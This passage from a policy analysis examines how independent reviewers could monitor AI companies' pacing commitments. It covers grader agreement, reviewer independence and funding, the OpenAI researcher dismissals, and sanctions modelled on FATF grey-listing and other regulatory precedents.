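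The NRC moved towards numbers, while Australia had done well with a few broad phrases, so the two cases seem to support opposite approaches. A UK government review of regulation noted that few empirical studies compare goals with rules, and that most real systems mix them. But both Australia and the NRC judged each problem by a single outcome, which was the residents' quality of life for Australia and damage to the reactor core for the NRC.

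AI reviewers have no agreed outcome of this kind, and no one can credibly calculate how much a weak monitoring system adds to the chance of losing control of a model. Developers could still copy the action matrix by agreeing in advance what follows from each grade, so they would only have to argue about the grade.

### Agreement on AI companies' commitments

A few researchers have graded AI companies' promises, and one team has published how often its graders agreed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration. The team divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for each company using public documents, and they agreed on 363 of the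 480 answers (75.6%).

They called this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive after allowing for chance. They did not publish kappa, which corrects for chance, with that figure. The companies' final scores averaged about 53%. If both graders initially said yes at about that rate, they would have agreed on about half the decisions by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.5, which is only moderate agreement.

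The graders had several advantages that reviewers of a pacing promise would lack. They worked on the same team, made their criteria more specific as disagreements emerged, and only had to answer yes or no. They still disagreed about almost a quarter of the decisions. Wang and colleagues named the vague wording of the promises as a core reason, asking, for example, what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy. Another reason was that some companies' documents were much more detailed than others'.

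In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded safety frameworks, which are closer to pacing promises. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, using seven levels from 0% to 100%. For each section, one researcher scored first, two others checked the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it cannot show how often independent graders would have agreed. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might disagree, for instance about whether a company has "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion.

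Comparisons with other published grades don't help much. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. But AI Lab Watch also considered companies' wider safety practices, so the two sets of grades partly measure different things.

Reviewers in both studies mainly had to judge whether a company had promised or published something. Reviewers of a pacing commitment would have to judge whether the company had done something well enough, which is harder. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for safety cases. A kappa of about 0.5 is therefore the best available guess for agreement between reviewers in AI, and it may well be too optimistic for words such as "adequate".

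### What raises agreement

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers work in pairs. In the Seattle trial, Ho randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to work with a colleague one day a week for 16 weeks. Each pair inspected restaurants together, scored them separately and then discussed their differences. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone, during or after the trial. Working in pairs led inspectors to detect 17% to 19% more violations in these solo inspections. Their results also seemed to vary less from one inspector to another.

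The increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anyone, so the group did not become consistent by becoming lenient. That is encouraging for AI, where reviewers may hesitate to criticise a company that gives them access. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, a later study in the same area, found that inspectors cited critical violations much more reliably than minor ones. A pacing agreement could therefore attach heavy consequences only to serious breaches.

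Paired reviewers need to record their own verdicts before they talk. Otherwise a junior reviewer may defer to a senior one, and nobody will know how much they disagreed. Training reviewers together can also give them the same blind spots, which would weaken the earlier proposal to act only when two reviewers find a breach.

Written precedents help reviewers who never meet reach the same verdict. The NRC publishes examples of problems its inspectors should treat as minor. A pacing body could likewise publish its decision after each dispute, without naming the company. If it decided that Anthropic had broken its 14-day wait because a safety engineer's work also sped up the next model, later reviewers would know how to treat similar cases. The collection might eventually grow as unmanageable as the American nursing-home rules, so somebody would have to prune it.

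Reviewers' reasons show where a disagreement comes from. If two reviewers relied on different evidence, they can exchange it, but if they interpreted "adequate" differently, they need a precedent. AI evaluators will often have different evidence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although evaluators often need at least 20, according to a voluntary industry standard. A reviewer who had 20 days might well reach a different verdict.

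Reviewers also need shared cases to practise on, and few real ones exist in frontier AI. The proposed standards body, SAFA, could write 100 fictional case files, half containing a breach, and require every auditor to judge them before accreditation. If two auditors agreed on 85 files and each found a breach in about half, their kappa would be about 0.70, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. With only 30 files, the margin would be about 0.26, too wide to distinguish moderate from nearly perfect agreement.

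When a breach is a matter of plain fact, such as a capabilities team using a new model on day five, the people who wrote the files would know the right answer, so they could measure each auditor's false-alarm and detection rates. Cooperation between rivals depends on those rates. If the question is whether safeguards were "adequate", the writers would have only their own opinion, so they could measure how often auditors agree but not how often they are right.

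## Can reviewers stay independent of the companies they review?

Auditors who agree with one another may still all be too lenient, especially if the company they review pays them. A rival company that suspects this will ignore their favourable verdicts.

### Why dependence does more harm under a vague standard

If an inspector reports that Anthropic waited 14 days and the logs show nine, anyone with the logs can prove the report false. But nobody can prove a reviewer wrong for calling Anthropic's safeguards "adequate", even if most experts would disagree, because the reviewer can defend the verdict as an honest opinion. A reviewer with something to lose can therefore choose the more favourable of two reasonable interpretations every time, perhaps without noticing the pattern.

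The earlier two-company example gives an idea of how much a loss of independence could weaken monitoring. Suppose the fairly good reviewers persuade themselves to drop half their adverse findings, whether or not those findings were right. Their detection rate falls from 60% to 30% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%. The discount factor needed for both companies to comply rises from 0.71 to 0.83. If breaches occur in 10% of quarters, the chance that a favourable verdict has missed a breach rises from just under 5% to about 7.6%.

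Payment is the most obvious reason for a reviewer to be lenient, but a reviewer who takes no money from a company may have other reasons. The company may choose its reviewer and be free to pick a different one next year. It controls access to its offices and systems, and can usually withdraw that access. It may be a likely future employer. Reviewers may also share its managers' beliefs about AI, or have friends or relatives on its staff.

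### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how reviewers are paid and chosen comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator.

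The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors had presumably not taken the readings they reported. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the readings.

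All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the experiment, which lasted two years. Half the plants in each region, chosen at random, entered a new system with four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated some of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of this, but the visits were unannounced.
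4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. This also suggests that better incentives can overcome any sympathy auditors feel for their clients.

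Average pollution from plants in the treatment group also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants that greatly exceeded the limits, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. AI developers have no such regulator, so honest reports might change their behaviour less.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. An AI body that copied only random assignment would have no reason to expect an 80% improvement. Weaker remedies may also fail, since the old system already had certification and a three-year limit, and neither kept auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them.

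Judgements are much harder to re-check than pollution readings. If a second agency samples the same chimney and finds twice as much smoke, the auditor has to explain the difference. But honest reviewers of AI companies will often disagree, as the researchers who graded the companies' promises to the Biden administration did on about 24% of answers. Suppose an honest reviewer disagrees with the re-checker at that rate, and a lenient one disagrees 35% of the time. A supervisor would need about 100 re-checked judgements to have roughly an 80% chance of catching the lenient reviewer and only a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one. If the supervisor re-checked one judgement in five, as in Gujarat, the reviewer would have to make about 500 judgements before there were enough to test. Paying reviewers to match the re-checker could also encourage them to guess its answers instead of giving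 their own.

### Arthur Andersen and the oversight of auditors

Financial auditors are paid by the companies they judge. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a warning. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. According to an internal email from February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, which collapsed that December, and the scandal put Andersen out of business.

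Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, must hire the auditor, and the partner in charge must rotate off after five years. But the company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of audit firms, as Duflo and colleagues note, but the Act did not include it.

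In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB still found that audit firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest American firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the PCAOB chooses many audits for inspection because they are risky, and poor evidence does not mean that a company's accounts are wrong. The figures also don't show how much of the poor work was due to dependence, since overworked auditors do poor work too. But the inspections show that outsiders can check a judgement without repeating it. The PCAOB's inspectors ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion, not whether they would have reached the same one. Somebody could check an AI evaluator's verdict of "adequate" in the same way, by asking which documents the evaluator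 read, whom they interviewed and which objections they followed up.

### Boeing's in-house reviewers

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the reviewers work for the company. The aviation regulator, the FAA, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. It used to appoint these employees itself, but by the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company was choosing them under FAA oversight. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

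A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had in several cases known of safety concerns and not passed them on. It also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey, in which 39% of respondents in this role had felt "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Later in 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person Boeing selected for the role and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work.

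Dependence was only part of the problem. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and they might have deceived an independent reviewer too. Still, the survey is unusually direct evidence that reviewers feel pressure from an employer. The White House Accord relies partly on a similar arrangement, because a team of the company's own employees checks its controls first. Embedded evaluators from outside are better protected, as long as their own employer doesn't need the company's business.

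### Who pays AI evaluators

METR charges developers nothing for its reviews, which protects it well against pressure through fees. It states that it is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and that it no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's head, Barnes, was open to such donations if they made up less than half of METR's funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR can afford the stricter rule, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026).

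METR still depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR disclosed that its work relies on strong working relationships with developers, and that this affected the design of the exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit option". That was probably necessary to get several rivals to take part, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it. But being able to leave quietly gives a developer some power over a reviewer that wants it to stay.

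In September, Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy with about 799,000 employees, announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would provide embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture describes the purpose more loosely as "AI safety". Anthropic's announcement does not support the claim in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over that period. Anthropic says it will fund Accenture's work directly, but neither company has announced a price for the contract.

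The fee may matter less than the companies' other business. Even $1 billion over five years would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over that period, at roughly $70 billion a year. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. An adverse finding that put customers off Claude would cost Accenture sales. Accenture reached a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it doesn't rely on Anthropic alone. The arrangement still resembles Andersen's at Enron, and Sarbanes-Oxley would probably forbid a financial auditor from partnering with a client this way.

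Goodfire, one of four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November, raises a milder version of the same problem. Its researchers will help debug and align models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for their work is OpenAI's own researchers. This work could be very useful to OpenAI, but Goodfire should not then judge whether those models are adequately aligned.

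Paid reviews will become more common once Illinois's annual audits begin. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the audits will start in January 2028 for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If each developer selects and pays its own auditor, Illinois will have copied the worst part of Gujarat's old system. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an auditor's worry about publishing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

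### Jobs, shares and shared beliefs

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire researchers who might otherwise work there. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic in two years has a reason not to upset it. People also move from developers to evaluators. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI auditing organisation AVERI, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Experience like his helps a reviewer know where to look, but former employees may still hold shares they cannot yet sell, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, and those who do would lose money by publishing bad news.

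Critics have also alleged closer ties. The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The claim about METR's funding is unconfirmed. METR's website doesn't name Open Philanthropy among its donors, although the list is incomplete. METR could confirm or refute the claim by publishing a full list of donors and amounts. Even if the claim were true, a grant from an organisation that Karnofsky has left would be a much weaker tie than a fee from Anthropic.

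Shared beliefs are harder to disclose. METR exists because its staff think people could lose control of advanced AI, and many people at Anthropic think so too. This might make METR stricter, since reviewers who fear a catastrophe are unlikely to approve weak safeguards. It might also make METR more willing to trust Anthropic than a developer whose managers dismiss the danger. A friendly reviewer would not have chosen to publish METR's November report on Anthropic's accelerating research, but one report is weak evidence of independence. Rivals would learn more if METR asked the same questions at Anthropic and OpenAI and published the answers side by side.

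### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them, and those employees depend on the company for their jobs. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

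Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details before passing material on, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. Wang said she was told she was being dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove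 it.

OpenAI disputes their account. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not publish the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

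Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot lawfully or decently disclose, and the three researchers may not have told the whole story. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, because nobody outside the investigation knows what the three did wrong. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear is plausible. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly the rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, calls those rules "a key early test" in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

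The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms, however, tightly limit contact with staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an engineer who thinks managers rushed the safety work would still have to let the company know before explaining why.

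### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with every form of dependence:

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Dependence on fees from the company under review | The companies' joint influence over the pool |
| Random assignment | The company's choice of reviewer | A shortage of qualified reviewers |
| Fixed terms | Fear of dismissal | Hope of a later job at the company |
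| Publication rights | The company's control over findings | Self-censorship to keep access |
| Protected staff contact | Management's control over what reviewers hear | Employees' fear of dismissal on other grounds |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy on leading developers, pooled in a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million per company. Five developers would provide $50 million to $250 million a year, enough to support several organisations of METR's size. Anthropic also says that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

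The main danger is that the companies would control the fund together and prefer lenient reviewers. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run it, with advice from civil society and industry. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers control, convene the founding members. The Forum would need to give up any role in appointments once the fund was running.

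Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient reviewer, but it requires several reviewers who can do the same job. Gujarat had private audit firms that could all measure smoke, whereas very few organisations can review a frontier developer, and one of them, METR, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Each new assignment would also reveal one company's secrets to people who had recently seen a rival's. A workable compromise might be to pick the reviewer at random from a shortlist and let the developer object only to a specific conflict of interest.

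Fixed terms help most if the developer cannot end them early. Capping their length, as in Gujarat, helps less, because a reviewer near the end of a term may still want the company's recommendation or a job there. Terms of one or two years would probably give reviewers time to understand the systems without becoming too close to the people who run them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its headings. A ban on joining the company for a year or two after a review would make a job there less tempting.

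Some reviewers already have fairly good publication rights. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo needs a statement from OpenAI before it can use what employees tell it in conversation, which could delay the most revealing evidence. A right to publish is also of little use if the reviewer is afraid to use it. A fixed publication date would help, because readers would notice a missing report. It would also help to require developers to explain publicly why they have withdrawn an evaluator's access.

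The most important remedy depends on the reviewer. Accenture and the auditors whom developers will hire in Illinois most need to be paid and appointed by someone other than the companies they review. METR already has its own money, so it would gain more from guaranteed access and from employees who feel safe talking to it.

Current law gives those employees only partial protection. California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to company managers. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. An agreement between a developer and its evaluators could extend the same protection to staff. The company would show its evidence to a neutral person bound by confidentiality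 before dismissing anyone who had acted as a contact for evaluators. In the OpenAI case, that person could have told the remaining staff whether the dismissals had anything to do with METR, without revealing what the three researchers had done.

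## Does an adverse finding change what a competitor does?

An independent reviewer's adverse finding gives rivals little reason to hold back if the company under review can ignore it. In his study of AI governance, Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: outsiders must be able to see what a company did, a competent body must be able to make the company justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on these conditions, partly because the Food and Drug Administration can issue recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation. METR can see much of what Anthropic does and publish its conclusions, but it cannot impose consequences.

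### What could follow an adverse finding

The possible responses range from publishing the finding to abandoning the agreement. They differ in how much they hurt a company that did nothing wrong, which matters because mistaken findings would be common. In the earlier calculation, where breaches occurred in 10% of quarters and the reviewers were fairly good, only 40% of adverse findings were correct.

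| Response | Cost to a company that broke its promise | Cost to a company that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Reputation, if customers or investors care | The same, until it clears its name |
| Required explanation | Embarrassment | Some staff time |
| Deadline, with worse to follow | Little, if it fixes the problem in time | The work of proving that it complied |
| Exclusion from the group | Approval, and any business that depends on it | The same, possibly for years |
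| Rivals resume the race | The future benefits of the agreement | The same |

Publicizing an adverse finding is the easiest response to arrange, but it may not hurt the developer. Anthropic had a successful first day of trading only two weeks after METR reported on the company's accelerating research. METR had not accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, but investors also have less reason to punish a company for moving too fast than for selling a dangerous product.

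Requiring a company to explain an adverse finding limits the harm from mistaken findings, because a company that kept its promise can show its evidence. A rule of this kind has required British listed companies since the 1990s to follow a code of good governance or explain publicly why they have not. But a company that broke its promise can usually write a plausible explanation too.

A deadline gives reviewers time to correct mistaken findings. Suppose a company has three months to comply after each adverse finding, and a different team then makes a longer check. This team wrongly finds against 5% of compliant companies and correctly finds against 90% of those still in breach. Over 100 quarters, the first reviewers make six correct findings and nine mistaken ones. If none of the six companies has fixed its breach, the second team confirms an average of 5.4 correct findings and 0.45 mistaken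 ones, so 92% of confirmed findings are right. This assumes that the second team is no more likely to make a mistake where the first team made one.

However, deadlines work better for unfinished safeguards than for bursts of speed. A developer that raced for one quarter and stopped before the deadline would pass the second check and keep its lead. For a waiting period, a better remedy would be to make the company give back the time. If Anthropic used a new model after nine days instead of 14, it could add days to its next wait. Adding only the five it had gained would not be enough, because reviewers miss some breaches. With fairly good reviewers, breaking the promise raises the chance of a penalty from 10% to 60%, so the penalty would have to be at least ten days to cancel the five-day gain. False alarms would then add an average of one day to each of a compliant company's waits, which it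 could probably tolerate.

Mistaken findings do serious harm when the response is exclusion or retaliation. An excluded company may take years to regain its place, and when rivals retaliate by resuming the race, every company suffers for a finding against one. In the repeated-game example, mistaken findings by fairly good reviewers ended an agreement between two honest companies after ten quarters on average. But retaliation is the only response that rivals can impose without anyone's help, so it remains the threat behind all the others. The milder responses are useful partly because companies can try them before retaliating.

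### How governments rate one another

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is probably the most complete example of peers who judge a quality and attach graded consequences to their verdicts. Governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that apply the same standards.

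FATF used to check mainly whether countries had the right laws. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that this was not enough, so assessors now concentrate on effectiveness. They rate each country as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether it actually investigates and punishes money laundering. "Effective" is therefore about as open to interpretation as "adequate", although assessors have a long written methodology for what to look for.

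An evaluation takes up to 18 months. FATF's president appoints the assessors, who are trained experts from other countries, and the country under review has no say in the choice. The country must prove that its system works, so missing evidence counts against it. The assessors visit, draft a report and hear the country's objections, and independent reviewers read the draft. The assessors then present their ratings to a plenary of all the members. The other members can overrule a rating only by consensus, and the country itself has no vote, so a single friendly government cannot overturn a bad rating.

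The consequences build up gradually. FATF's *5th Round Procedures*, which it drew up before the current round began in 2024 and has since amended, describes these stages:

| Stage | What leads to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced follow-up | For example, a low rating on one outcome or moderate ratings on six | Experts from other countries check progress |
| Referral for review | For example, low ratings on six outcomes | The country has an observation period to fix the problems |
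| Public listing (the "grey list") | Important problems remain | FATF names the country and agrees a timetable with it |
| Stronger warning | Too little progress, or no political commitment | FATF asks members to have their banks make extra checks |
| Call for countermeasures | Continued failure | FATF may ask all countries to act against the risk |

The observation period lasts about a year. Countries that avoid referral normally have three years to deal with their problems, according to FATF (2022). To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan, and then at least five people have to visit and confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

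A FATF rating stands unless the other members agree to change it, but FATF needs consensus to issue a public statement. A few allies could therefore block a public statement about a country even when they could not improve its ratings. An industry body of five AI developers should not copy the consensus rule for public statements, because one sympathetic member could keep an adverse finding secret.

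This process is also far too slow for AI. An 18-month evaluation followed by a year of observation would take two and a half years. A developer that needed six months to train each generation of models could train five generations before its peers named it.

### What listing costs a country

U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* emphasises that FATF attaches no formal sanctions to the grey list. The damage to listed countries comes from banks and investors. Some banks drop customers there because the extra checks cost more than the business is worth, and some investors treat the list as a quick guide to risk.

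Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, tried to measure the effect. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had listed. The main difficulty was that weak institutions may both reduce investment in a country and make it more likely to be listed. In a simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries, the effect of weak institutions would then look like an effect of listing.

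To deal with this, the researchers assembled 2,842 variables that might matter, including credit ratings, exchange rates, American interest rates and combinations of these. They then used double-selection lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows, and again to find those that best predicted listing. They then used an ordinary regression to estimate the effect of listing, holding constant every variable that either run had selected.

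They found that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is about $1.9 billion less foreign money each quarter around the time of listing.

The estimate is less solid than the narrow technique suggests, because listings made up only about 0.7% of the observations. The main result covers the period from three quarters before FATF's announcement to three quarters after it, and the estimate ranges from 4.8% to 8.2% depending on the window's length. Because the window opens before the announcement, the result also includes the reactions of investors who expected the listing.

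*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a smaller effect. It used banking, capital-flow and currency data, and looked separately for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. Inflows fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. U4 cites a 2022 study that found no evidence that capital flows fell in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia after FATF listed them. Listing probably reduces inflows on average, but the IMF figure looks like the upper end of the plausible range.

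Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost flows returned after FATF took countries off the list. They suggest that banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended. A mistaken listing could therefore keep hurting a country after FATF corrected it. An AI developer would face the same risk if cloud providers or insurers stopped dealing with it after an adverse finding.

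### Unequal treatment and box-ticking

Most countries try hard to get off the list. According to U4, FATF had publicly identified 98 jurisdictions by June 2023, and 72 of them (73%) had made the reforms it required. That rate is impressive for a body that cannot fine anyone, but the figures come from FATF itself and do not measure how many countries would have reformed anyway.

Whether the reforms reduce crime is much less certain. Pol (2018) argued in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that many of FATF's "outcomes" are really activities and outputs. A country can file more reports of suspicious payments, for example, without catching more criminals. Uganda passed several laws and left the list in November 2017, but returned in February 2020 after a new evaluation found further problems. Lagarda and Verastegui also note that their results concern financial pressure, not money laundering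 itself.

AI developers could respond to a pacing agreement in the same way. A company under pressure to prove that its safeguards were adequate might hire more safety staff, hold more review meetings and produce longer reports. Reviewers could count all of these without learning whether the company had slowed down.

Critics also complain that FATF treats countries unequally. *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, from the British security think tank RUSI, points out that South Africa is the only African country that belongs to FATF in its own right. The others must meet standards they had little part in writing. RUSI argues that a uniform standard is especially hard on poor countries, whose police may have more urgent crimes to deal with. Its *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* adds that giving in to FATF can be unpopular at home for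 this reason.

Rich countries can also have serious faults without being listed. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest effectiveness rating for preventing the misuse of companies, but one low rating is not enough for referral. Members can still be listed, as South Africa was in 2023. FATF has responded to critics by revising its procedures to focus on the countries that pose the greatest risk. It has also invited some non-members to its meetings, and FATF (2025) reports that Jamaica and Nigeria joined Kenya as guests.

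SAFA, the proposed standards body for AI, could easily provoke the same complaint. If it judged developers of open models by standards that its three founders had written without them, those developers would have good reason to call the result unfair.

### What became of the 2023 promises

Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Unlike FATF, the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance and attached no penalties. Wang and colleagues give the best available picture of what the companies did.

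A company scored one point on each of the 30 questions if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

Even that average slightly overstates how well the companies did. Fourteen of them received full marks for helping people identify AI-generated sound and images, but many did not make models that produced either. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

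The companies did much worse on third-party reporting, which means offering rewards to outsiders who find faults in their systems. They averaged 34%, and eight scored zero. They did worse still on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores it reports imply the lower figure.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies chose to publish, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, which a company may have good reasons not to describe. It matters much less for third-party reporting, because people need to know about a reward before it can attract many reports. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would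 have done the same without it.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, tried to fill some of the gaps with a newer scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, which graded the safety practices of eight AI companies and gave none of them more than a C+. The institute sent the companies a questionnaire as well as reading their documents, but the companies could still decide what to reveal. The index also covers safety in general, so it does not test whether they kept particular promises.

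Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done about it. That would make scoring fairer, but it would not give a low-scoring company a stronger reason to improve. For pacing, six months is also too long to wait.

### Leaving by redrafting

A company can avoid an adverse finding by changing its commitment. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reviewer who compared Anthropic's conduct in March 2026 with the policy then in force could have found full compliance.

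Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make anyone safer, because if the most careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also added duties, including regular risk reports and a public plan for improving its safety work, so the new version was not simply weaker than the old one.

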